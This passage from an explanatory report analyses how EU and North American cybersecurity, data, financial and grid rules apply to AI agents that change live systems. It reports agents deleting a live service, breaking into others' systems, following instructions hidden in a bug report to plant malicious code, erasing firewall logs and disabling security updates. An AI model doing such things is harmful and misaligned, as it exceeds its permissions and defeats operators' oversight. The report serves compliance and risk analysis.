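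The logging rules are a practical reason to give agents separate accounts. Where appropriate, firms must record everything done through administrator accounts, along with changes to critical configuration and backup files. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the log may attribute its actions to the engineer, and investigators might not be able to tell which of them deleted a file. Google avoids this problem by giving agents their own identities.

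Two further rules would limit the damage if an agent acted on the wrong system. Firms must separate production systems from development and testing systems, and they must store backups outside the network of the system they protect. NIS2 does not cover an individual with a website, like Alexey Grigorev. But a cloud company whose agent mistook a live system for a spare copy might have to explain why the two were not better separated.

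A covered firm that buys its agent must also oversee the supplier. Where appropriate, the contract should require the supplier to report security incidents and allow audits. The firm must also analyse the risks when a supplier changes its product, presumably including when it replaces the model inside an agent. A marketplace that lets such updates install automatically should at least know when they happen.

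### Is an accidental outage a reportable incident?

Under NIS2, a firm may have to report an outage that its own agent caused by mistake. The directive defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that computer systems provide, so it does not require an attack. The first report must indicate, where applicable, whether the firm suspects a malicious act, which would be unnecessary if only attacks counted.

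The incident must also be significant, which generally means that it has caused or could cause severe disruption to the firm's services, financial loss to the firm or considerable damage to others. A command that a safety check blocks before it does any harm is only a "near miss", which firms may report voluntarily.

A firm has three main deadlines for a significant incident:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the firm sends an early warning to the national incident response team or another authority.
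- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact.
- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report, including the likely root cause and what it has done in response.

Where appropriate, it must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

According to the European Commission, a firm becomes aware of a significant incident once it has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that the incident has occurred. If an agent diagnoses an outage at two in the morning and an engineer reads its notes at nine, it is unclear when the 24-hour reporting period began. It would be awkward for the firm to rely on the later time because it delegated the assessment to the agent, so the agent should alert a person as soon as an outage might be reportable.

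For digital businesses, the Commission's regulation replaces the general test with fixed thresholds. These are the main ones for outages:

| Type of provider | Complete outage | Slow or partial service |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, managed services and content delivery networks | More than 30 minutes | More than 5% of EU users or 1 million of them, for over an hour |
| Data centres | Any length | More than an hour |
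| Domain name services | More than 30 minutes | Average response above 10 seconds for over an hour |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Any length, if it affects more than 5% of EU users or 1 million of them | The same number of users, for any length of time |

Where the table gives both a percentage and a number, the smaller figure applies. Scheduled interruptions and the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance are exempt. The exemption would not cover an agent's deletion of a live service during a maintenance window, because the deletion was not part of the plan.

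Whether a company must report an outage like the Kiro one can depend on what counts as a service. The Kiro outage lasted 13 hours, far above the 30-minute limit. If a similar outage hit EU customers and Cost Explorer counted as a cloud service in its own right, AWS would have to report it. But AWS could argue that Cost Explorer is only one function of a larger service. The European Commission treats the loss of a function as limited availability, which AWS would have to report only if it affected enough EU users. An outage confined to one region, as Amazon described this one, might well fall below that threshold.

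Marketplaces have less room to argue that an outage need not be reported. Read literally, the rules would require a large marketplace to report a complete five-minute outage if it affected more than 5% of its EU users. This could apply to a retailer that hosts other traders on its site if a coding agent deploying changes unsupervised caused such an outage.

Firms must also report an incident that has caused or could cause a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The European Commission includes lost revenue, staff overtime and compensation to customers in that figure. Smaller incidents count as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the threshold. For example, an agent might make three costly mistakes in different parts of a web shop. The firm may have to report them as one incident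 if it attributes them all to the agent's excessive permissions, but may not have to report any of them if it attributes each to a different setting.

When a model breaks into another organisation's systems, as happened in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, NIS2 places the duty to report mainly on the victim. A covered digital provider must report a successful break-in that it suspects is malicious and that could cause severe disruption. The model's developer would probably not have to report if its own services kept running, because Article 23 applies to incidents that significantly affect the reporting firm's services.

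### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies when a manufacturer makes such a product available commercially on the EU market. Unlike the AI Act, it has no rule for products that a firm puts into service for its own use. It therefore generally does not cover software that a firm writes and runs only for itself, or an agent the firm builds to maintain that software.

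But if an agent writes code for a product the firm sells, the firm is responsible for that code as if an employee had written it. At a company like Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, this could cover much of the software it sells.

The seller of the retailer's coding agent may also be a manufacturer under the Act, at least if customers install the agent on their own machines. The seller would then have to design the agent securely, fix its vulnerabilities and provide security updates. These duties would give the retailer some protection against attackers who try to take over the agent, but much less against the agent misreading a ticket.

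The line between sold and in-house software is sometimes unclear. A web shop is not normally a product under the Act, but a shopping app that customers download probably is. The product also includes any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the app needs to perform one of its functions. If the app cannot take orders without the retailer's servers, the software on those servers may be part of the product, and the agent may be changing a regulated product when it updates that software. The same could apply to a bank's mobile app and the systems behind it.

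Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and test its security regularly. They must also check that components from other suppliers do not weaken its security. A firm whose agent adds open-source packages to a product would therefore need a way to vet them, since the agent may choose a package that no employee has heard of.

The Act as adopted takes effect in stages:

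- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This includes products that were already on the market.
- From 11 December 2027, the main design and maintenance requirements apply. Products sold before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

The reporting duty starts with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, as under NIS2, but different events trigger it. If a coding agent accidentally introduces a security flaw, the manufacturer does not have to report it until somebody exploits it. But suppose an attacker hides instructions in a bug report, and the agent follows them and adds malicious code to the next version of an accounting program. The manufacturer would have to report this as a severe incident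 even if it caught the code before any customer was harmed, because the incident could have put malicious code into the product.

### Agents with access to personal data

The GDPR applies to almost every firm in the EU, so it covers the ordinary retailer that the other two laws may miss. It matters once an agent can reach a live database with customers' names, addresses or orders. The retailer is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and remains responsible whatever the agent does.

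Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident and regular testing of the security measures. The retailer would probably need to keep backups that the agent cannot delete, and give the agent read-only access or an anonymised copy where that is enough. If the agent sends customer records to a model on the AI developer's servers, the retailer will usually also need a data processing contract with the seller or the developer.

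An agent can also use more personal data than it needs, even if it loses none. To fix a rounding error in the checkout, it might read thousands of complete orders when ten invented ones would do. The GDPR requires firms to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. Steptoe points out that this is hard to ensure when an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, and that an agent with lasting memory can gradually build profiles of people. The bank could reduce this risk by clearing its agent's memory after each repair and keeping customer data out of the agent's notes.

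An agent that wipes a customer database causes a personal data breach even if it had permission to delete files, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental destruction and loss. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, also treats a temporary loss of access as a breach unless it results from planned maintenance. The wipe is therefore still a breach if the firm restores the database from a backup the next morning.

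Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the firm to tell those people too. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat a hospital's loss of access to critical patient data as a risk, but not a media company's inability to send its newsletter for several hours. A web shop that loses its order history for an hour is closer to the newsletter case. A bank may have to notify the authority if an outage stops customers from paying their rent. Firms must keep an internal record of every breach, including those they do not report.

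Regulators have also begun to address agents directly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a description of agentic AI by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and advice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to build security into autonomous agents from the start. The threats ENISA identifies include agents that gain more access than they should and attackers who corrupt an agent's memory. This is useful background, but the general rules on breaches are more helpful to a firm whose agent has deleted customer records.

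### Proposed changes to incident reporting

If a database is deleted, a firm can currently have to file separate reports under NIS2 and the GDPR, often with different authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing both laws through the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a single entry point through which firms would report once and the relevant authorities would share the information.

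The proposed change to the GDPR matters more for agents. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, firms would have to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, within 96 hours. Many accidents with agents would probably fall below that threshold, because a firm with good backups can often restore the data before anyone is seriously harmed. Authorities would then learn less about how often agents damage personal data.

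None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour rule still applies. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states would replace the single EU entry point with one in each country. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, an article from a Swedish business federation, attributes a pause in that work to disagreements within Parliament's largest group.

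The Commission also proposed separate amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, mainly to clarify which organisations it covers and reduce the burden on smaller ones.

### Testing, autonomy and disclosure

A firm could comply with all three laws without testing how its agent behaves when a ticket is ambiguous or a server has a misleading name. The NIS2 rules for digital businesses require tests of changes and security measures, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires tests of products. A digital business that buys an agent critical to security must also check that the agent meets the business's own security requirements. A careful firm could include the agent's judgement in those requirements, but many will probably check only things like encryption and access.

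The laws limit autonomy only indirectly. Restricted permissions reduce what an agent can do, and a risk assessment may lead a firm to require human approval for deleting a database. But no general rule requires a person to make such decisions, and a firm that considers the risk acceptable can let the agent act alone. A regulator could object after a serious outage that the firm's measures were not proportionate. That threat may have some effect, since NIS2 allows the most important organisations to be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and some countries set higher limits.

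These laws are weakest on disclosure. The final NIS2 report must give the likely root cause, and a GDPR notification must describe the nature of the breach, but neither law expressly requires the firm to say that AI was involved. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on misconfigured access controls, and a firm could give the same explanation in an official report without saying anything false. The authority could ask whether an agent was involved, but it would have to suspect this first.

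## What do financial rules require of agents that change live systems?

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank may let an AI agent change its live systems but must not let it approve its own changes. DORA has applied since January 2025 and replaces much of NIS2 for financial firms. It has no rules specific to AI, but it covers the operations agent in the second example because it applies to every change to a bank's systems, whether an engineer, a script or an agent makes it. Supervisors also expect banks to check the statistical models they rely on, but those rules fit agents less well, and the American version leaves agents out.

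### What DORA requires of every change

Article 9 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires changes to be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". The bank's management body bears ultimate responsibility for technology risk and cannot pass the blame to an engineer or a supplier.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware and security settings, however small. The bank's procedures must include:

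- a check that the change meets security requirements, and an assessment of its effect on existing protections;
- a record of its purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome;
- controlled testing and effective quality assurance;
- a fall-back procedure for stopping the change or recovering from it;
- independence between the functions that approve changes and those that request or make them.

The last item goes further than the NIS2 rules for digital businesses, which don't specify who must approve a change. DORA's requirements are proportionate to a firm's size and risk, and some small firms follow a simplified version. A bank that runs payment systems could hardly use either provision to avoid independent approval.

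### Can an agent approve a change?

An agent that writes, approves and deploys a change does not satisfy Article 17, because the same function makes and approves the change. Having the agent review its own work in a separate step would not help.

It is harder to say whether a second agent may review the first agent's changes. The regulation refers to "functions", not people, and Article 17 does not expressly require a person to approve each change. A bank could therefore argue that a reviewing agent is independent of the agent that wrote the code. The European Commission says the separation is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure an objective evaluation. Two copies of the same model are a poor way to achieve this because they would probably miss the same errors, and an instruction that an attacker hides in the code could affect both. The bank's argument would be stronger if the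 reviewing agent ran on a different model, was controlled by a separate team and had instructions that the first agent could not change.

Even then, a supervisor might reasonably insist that the approving function include a person who can answer for the decision. A bank that relied only on a second agent to approve changes to its payment systems would take a considerable legal risk. It could use the agent to find faults and still have an engineer approve the change.

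The rule also affects a much more common arrangement, in which an engineer asks a coding agent for a change, reads the result and approves it. Article 17 separates approving a change from both requesting and implementing it. Because the engineer requested the change, the bank needs a second engineer or another independent approver.

A bank would struggle to show effective quality assurance if a second person signed off hundreds of changes a day without reading the code. It could reduce the number of decisions by approving narrow types of change in advance, such as adding servers within a fixed limit when traffic rises. Article 17 seems to allow this, because it regulates the bank's procedures and does not expressly require a separate decision for each change. But a broad permission such as "fix whatever is broken" would let the agent decide which changes it was allowed to make.

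### Restarts, reversals and emergency fixes

Much of what the bank's agent does at night may not need new approval. Restarting a failed service normally leaves the software and its settings as they were, so it is probably not a change under Article 17. Reversing a faulty update is a change, but the bank must already have a fall-back procedure for the update. If an independent approver accepted that procedure along with the update, the agent can follow it without new approval.

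Suppose neither remedy works and the agent writes a new fix overnight. Article 17 allows emergency changes with adequate safeguards, and requires the bank to document, reassess and approve them afterwards. The bank could let the agent install the fix and have an engineer review it in the morning. Later approval does not protect customers from a bad fix, so the safeguards at the time matter more. They might include a dry run, a limit on how many servers the agent may change at once, and an automatic return to the previous version.

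| What the bank's agent does | What Article 17 probably requires |
|---|---|
| Restarts a service without altering it | No change approval |
| Reverses an update under its fall-back procedure | Independent approval of the procedure beforehand |
| Writes and installs an emergency fix | Safeguards at the time and independent approval afterwards |
| Installs a routine improvement | Independent approval beforehand |

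The exception would lose its purpose if the agent decided what counted as an emergency and treated every fault as one. The bank should define emergencies in advance, for example as a payment service failure that a restart has not fixed.

### Accounts, permissions and tests

The access rules make it hard for a bank to run an agent through an engineer's account. The European Commission requires banks to identify the people and systems that access their information, and to be able to tell at all times who did what. Staff must have their own accounts. If an agent worked through an engineer's account, it would be less clear from the record which of them had acted, and the same problem would arise under NIS2.

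Banks must limit each account to the access it needs and avoid combinations of rights that would allow someone to circumvent a control. An agent that can both write code and edit the list of approvers has such a combination, even if it has never used it. The bank must also protect its logs from tampering, so an agent with administrator rights should not be able to delete the record of what it did. For systems that support critical functions, the bank must make any necessary changes to access rights at least every six months.

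DORA also goes further than the general cybersecurity laws on testing. Under Article 16 of the delegated regulation, a bank must test and approve all its technology systems before using them and after maintenance. The tests must show that a new system can perform as intended. An operations agent is one of these systems, so the bank must test the agent as well as the changes it makes. For an agent that repairs payment systems, a serious test would include misleading server names and alerts with more than one plausible cause.

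In its 2025 guidance on technology risks from AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, applies the same rules to code whether people or machines write it. Before the code goes live, a bank must therefore review it and test it both by analysing the text ("static" testing) and by running the program ("dynamic" testing). BaFin adds that the code may call AI functions the user does not know about. For example, a repair script might send error logs to an outside model.

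BaFin also applies the change rules to AI systems themselves. When the bank alters its agent, it should have an independent review, documented tests and a way to restore the old version. The bank would be wise to treat a new standing instruction the same way, since it can change what the agent does as much as new code can.

BaFin describes its guidance as voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations. *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, makes the guidance sound stricter than it is, concluding that firms must fully embed AI systems in their existing governance and testing. The difference has limited practical effect, because DORA and the delegated regulation are binding anyway.

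### Does the bank have to report an outage?

If the agent takes down the payment system by mistake, the bank will probably have to report the outage. DORA defines an incident as an event "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromises its systems and harms data or services. As under NIS2, an incident need not be malicious. Even if the agent chose to delete a service, as Kiro reportedly did, the resulting outage would still be unplanned by the bank.

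The duty to report applies to major incidents, which have a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. A function is critical or important if, for example, its disruption would materially impair the soundness or continuity of the bank's services. Payments should normally qualify. If an agent breaks the staff canteen's menu page, the bank does not have to report it, because it is not a major incident.

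The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines:

- The first notification is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the bank classifies it as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification.
- An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, with an update once normal operations resume.
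- The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

Some financial firms get extra time to report incidents at weekends, but banks do not for the first two reports. If a bank lets an agent work alone on a Saturday night and classify incidents, the four-hour reporting period may start when the agent labels an incident as major, even if no employee has read its message.

The final report must give the root causes and the costs. Springlex (2025), an unofficial online copy of the reporting form, has separate fields for broad and detailed classifications of the cause. The European Commission does not list AI involvement among the required contents. A bank could therefore leave the agent's part in an outage unclear, as a firm could in a NIS2 report.

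A financial supervisor still has a better chance than most authorities of finding out that an agent caused an incident. After a major incident disrupts a bank's core activities, the bank must review the causes and whether staff followed the established procedures. Most banks must tell the supervisor on request what they changed as a result. BaFin also recommends that banks label AI-related incidents in their own records. If banks did this consistently, a supervisor could ask for all the labelled incidents and see whether agents were causing a pattern of small failures.

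### The model supplier as a service provider

If the bank's agent uses a model on the AI developer's servers, the developer is probably an "ICT third-party service provider", DORA's term for a business that supplies digital or data services on an ongoing basis. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, a developer that only published it for download probably isn't one, and the bank has more testing and maintenance to do itself.

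BaFin advises banks to assess the risks of using a cloud supplier before signing a contract, including the risks from retraining or otherwise changing the model, even when the supplier makes all the changes. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set clear service levels and give the bank and its supervisor the right to audit the supplier.

An operations agent arguably "supports" payments, even though they would continue if it went offline because engineers could take over its work. The agent can stop payments by making a mistake, and the bank depends on it to restart them. It would be imprudent to classify the supplier's service as unimportant just because the bank can manage without it during quiet periods.

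BaFin warns that suppliers may change a model without notice, which makes testing difficult. A bank's agent could then behave differently than it did in tests, even though nobody at the bank had changed anything. Since BaFin treats the model as part of the bank's software, the bank has a good reason to apply its change procedures to the new version. To do that, it needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version or gives it time to test the next one.

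The bank also needs an exit plan for a service that supports a critical function. BaFin suggests ensuring that the bank can export models and training data, but an AI developer is unlikely to hand over its most valuable model. More realistically, the bank could switch to another developer's model after retesting the agent with it, or return the work to engineers. Engineers can take over only if the bank still employs people who know how to repair the systems without the agent.

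### Is an agent a "model"?

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. A wrong estimate can cost a bank a lot of money, so supervisors developed a discipline called model risk management. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, has sufficiently independent people validate them, and monitors whether they still work. If this discipline applied to the operations agent, the bank would have to examine the agent's judgement more systematically than DORA's general testing rules require.

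Current US guidance on model risk management for banks excludes generative and agentic AI, in a footnote, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The three main federal banking regulators issued this guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, the standard since 2011. The Federal Reserve's version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

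Most operations agents would probably fall outside the guidance even without the footnote. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A language model calculates probabilities to choose its next word, but the bank uses the agent for the resulting commands and diagnoses, and a command to restart a server is not a quantitative estimate.

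The guidance may still cover some of the tools an agent uses. For example, an agent might consult a conventional machine-learning program that estimates the chance of a disk failing within a week. That program produces a number, and the guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A bank could therefore have reason to validate the program but not the agent that decides how to respond to its forecast.

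Agents excluded from the guidance still face some supervision. The Federal Reserve expects banks to use their general risk management to determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise stresses that agents are not exempt from the expectations that apply to banks in general. The guidance itself is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Failing to follow it does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

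*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade publication American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. That is fair, but applying the old framework to agents would not have answered the questions either. A bank can validate a default forecast by comparing it with what borrowers later did. But when an agent restarts a server and the fault disappears, the bank cannot easily tell whether the restart fixed it or the fault would have cleared anyway. The regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

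The UK and Canada define models more broadly. SS1/23, a 2023 supervisory statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, counts quantitative methods with qualitative output as models. An agent built on a language model could fit that definition, since language models use statistical techniques and a repair plan is a qualitative output. The statement is addressed to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Its definition expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods that turn input data into results, and it does not require those results to be numbers.

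| Guidance | Output that a model produces | Is an operations agent a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Quantitative estimates | No, the guidance excludes agentic AI |
| UK: SS1/23 | Quantitative or qualitative output | Arguably |
| Canada: E-23 | Results | Probably, from May 2027 |

A British or Canadian bank that accepts the broader reading would have to list the agent in its inventory and have it validated. An American bank need not list the same agent. The difference may be small for some agents, because these frameworks require less effort when the risk is lower. A coding agent that only drafts code for engineers to check might need little more than an inventory entry.

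### What supervisors have said about agents

Financial supervisors have said more about AI in general than about agents that repair a bank's own systems. BaFin's guidance expressly sets aside the autonomy of AI systems and treats them as combinations of hardware and software, so it does not explain when an agent may act without approval. BaFin does suggest human review of safety-critical answers from AI assistants, and possibly limits on the use of language models in systems that support critical functions. Both suggestions could clearly apply to an operations agent for payments.

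BaFin gained a second role in July 2026, when Germany's law implementing the AI Act took effect. Fiedler (2026) points out in *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* that this role does not cover every AI system in a financial firm. The bank's operations agent is not high-risk under the AI Act, so BaFin would examine it mainly under DORA.

BaFin's president, Mark Branson, has emphasised that people must be able to intervene in decisions and reverse them, according to *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* by the security company usd. That principle is easiest to apply to a decision about a customer, such as refusing a loan. If it also covered operations, an agent could restart a service freely but would need much tighter limits on deleting a database, because a person cannot always reverse a deletion.

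In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that expressly include AI agents. Under the guidelines, firms would keep an inventory of their AI and match controls to its risks. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

Supervisors are also pressing banks to strengthen their defences against attackers who use AI. Reuters (2026) reported in May that BaFin would conduct targeted inspections, and quoted Branson's warning that new models would exploit vulnerabilities "ever more rapidly". Faster attacks leave banks less time to install security fixes, which makes an agent that can write and deploy them overnight more attractive. Under Article 17, someone independent must still approve the fixes before installation or, in an emergency, soon afterwards.

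## What do energy and health rules require?

Electricity and health rules already cover some internal agents because they apply to any system that keeps a grid running or a medicine safe. A North American grid operator must authorise many of the changes that its agent makes. A drug manufacturer must validate software that patients never see, using documented tests to show that it does its job. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, and provisions written only for people logging in fit agents badly. Cybersecurity agencies give the most specific advice on agents, but it is not binding.

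### Which grid systems the American standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that these standards are mandatory and enforceable. The cybersecurity standards are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards.

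NERC's CIP standards protect the "bulk electric system", roughly the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. Operators sort the computer systems that run it into high, medium and low impact. The two standards that matter most for agents are *CIP-004-7*, on access, and *CIP-010-4*, on changes. Both apply to high-impact and medium-impact systems. They bind transmission companies, generators and the bodies that balance supply and demand. They also bind local distribution companies, but only those that own certain equipment for protecting or restarting the grid. Low-impact systems have lighter rules, which FERC (2026) strengthened in a separate order in March.

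If the grid operator in the third example ran a large North American network, its control-room software would almost certainly be high or medium impact. The operator's agent would normally fall outside these standards if it worked only on the company's billing system. Whether NERC's standards apply depends on the grid function of the system the agent touches, whereas the AI Act's coverage depends mainly on what the provider intends the agent to do.

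### Can an agent hold access meant for people?

The purpose of CIP-004-7 is to reduce the risk from "individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems", BES being the bulk electric system. Before giving someone electronic access to a high-impact system, the operator must:

- train that person in cybersecurity, and repeat the training at least every 15 months;
- confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal records, including in other places where the person lived for six months or more;
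- decide that the person needs the access.

The operator must verify every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation record. At least every 15 months, it must check that all user accounts have only the privileges they need. The same rules apply to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach.

An agent has no criminal record or residence history to check. The more natural reading is that an agent is software, like a backup program, and that the personal checks apply only to the people behind it, though a strict auditor might conclude that the agent can't have access at all. If the agent is treated as software, it can have access, but the part of the standard meant to establish trustworthiness doesn't apply to it. The review of privileges probably still does, if the agent's account counts as a user account. NERC seems to have had people in mind there too, since its example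 of good evidence refers to the work of "people assigned to each account".

The people who instruct the agent are a more practical problem. If an engineer who has had no background check writes a ticket and the agent carries it out in the control room, the engineer has in effect changed a system that the standard would not let them touch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in five countries, calls this the "confused deputy" pattern. A cautious operator would let only vetted staff instruct the agent, and have one of them approve any ticket from anyone else.

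CIP-004-7 also covers contractors and service vendors, so employees of the agent's supplier who can log in to the agent and control it may need checks too. Running the agent through a vetted engineer's account would make it hard to tell from the logs which actions were the agent's and which were the engineer's, as it would under NIS2 and DORA.

The next version, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, keeps the reference to individuals, so its stated purpose does not settle the matter.

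### What counts as a change?

Under CIP-010-4, an operator records a "baseline" for each system, listing its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The operator must authorise and document every change that departs from the baseline, check afterwards that the change has not weakened required security controls, and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test such changes before making them in production, where technically feasible, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

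The grid operator's agent installs updates and corrects settings. The updates clearly need authorisation. Many changes to settings do not, because the baseline excludes settings inside a program, even though a wrong one could leave the control room unable to see the state of the network. Coding agents expose a similar gap. The baseline must include the version of commercial and open-source software, but for custom software it need only show that the software is present. Under a literal reading, an agent could rewrite one of the operator's own scripts without departing from the baseline. An auditor might not accept that reading, and recording the version takes the operator very little effort.

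The required tests also check only whether security controls still work after a change, so a change can pass and still make the grid harder to run. This fits the standard's purpose, which is to stop unauthorised changes and protect systems from compromise. Other NERC standards cover protective equipment and the running of the grid, but CIP-010-4 offers limited protection against mistakes by an authorised agent.

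Unlike the EU's financial rules, CIP-010-4 does not expressly require the person or system approving a change to be independent of whoever makes it. NERC's example of evidence is an authorisation by "the individual or group with the authority to authorize the change". This wording suggests that the approver is a person, but the examples are not exhaustive.

### The next version accepts automated changes

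NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the successor to CIP-010-4, drops the baseline requirement. Operators will instead have to authorise changes that alter how a security control behaves. As evidence, NERC will accept change records "authorizing systems to automate changes". That wording comes closer to describing an agent than anything in CIP-010-4.

An operator would take a risk by reading this as permission to approve its agent once and then leave it to work. FERC approved the new standards to accommodate virtualisation, in which several software-defined computers share one physical machine. The tools that create and remove those computers typically follow fixed rules, so whoever approves the tool largely knows what it will do. An agent chooses its own changes, so here, as under DORA, an authorisation limited to named types of change would be easier to defend than a blanket one.

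| What the agent does | Does it need authorisation under CIP-010-4? | Under CIP-010-5? |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a new version of the control-room software | Yes | Yes, if it alters a security control |
| Opens a network port | Yes | Yes, if it alters a security control |
| Weakens the password rules | Probably not under this standard | Yes |
| Changes an alarm threshold for grid voltage | Probably not | Probably not |
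| Restarts a server without altering it | No | No |

CIP-010-5 also removes the words "where technically feasible" from the duty to test changes to high-impact systems in advance. The standard makes an exception for "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which NERC's glossary defines to include an existing software failure that affects safety or reliability. Because operations agents are largely meant to repair failures, an agent could use this exception often unless the operator defines emergencies in advance, as a bank should.

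The standards' starting date is unclear. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but the standards start with the first calendar quarter that begins 24 months after FERC's order takes effect. Troutman gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026, which would make the starting date 1 July 2028. Operators may switch early, from six months after the order takes effect, which would be late November 2026. Those that do will also have to manage the new virtual systems and the interfaces that control them. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that cloud services and vendor-supported platforms may add to an operator's supply chain duties. That could matter for an agent whose model runs on the developer's servers.

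NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, but unlike a reliability standard, it does not create duties. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a surge of research and new products while the power system is becoming more complex.

### Europe's electricity code

In 2024 the EU adopted a cybersecurity code for electricity, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, which applies to organisations that authorities identify as having a high or critical impact on electricity flows between countries. It requires them to carry out risk assessments and apply security controls specific to the sector, in addition to their general duties under NIS2.

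If the grid operator is one of these organisations, it should include the agent in those assessments, whether or not the agent is high-risk under the AI Act, because an attacker who took over the agent could change control-room software. The code's reporting duties centre on cyberattacks, so if the agent cut the power by mistake, the operator would more likely have to report the outage under NIS2.

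### What security agencies advise

Cybersecurity agencies have been more specific about AI than these binding rules, but operators don't have to follow their advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and partners from six other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands. The guidance covers AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as switches, pumps and turbines. It states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary".

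The agencies conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such systems, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say language models typically work in a company's business network, possibly on data exported from the control systems. The agencies prefer that operators send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to those systems.

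The grid operator's agent has write access to the control-room software, which is the opposite of what the guidance recommends. To follow the guidance, the operator could move the agent to the business network and let it draft updates there. Engineers would then test each update on separate equipment and put it through the normal change process. The agencies also want a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

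In later guidance specifically on agents, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Each agent should have its own identity, which would help a grid operator with its access reviews. A person should approve actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and the agent should not decide when it needs approval.

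One scenario in the guidance resembles the grid example. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. In another example, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts.

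The agencies also address whether one agent may approve another's work, which the EU's financial rules leave open. They would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but for high-stakes actions they want a person to approve as well. This is slightly inconsistent with their advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

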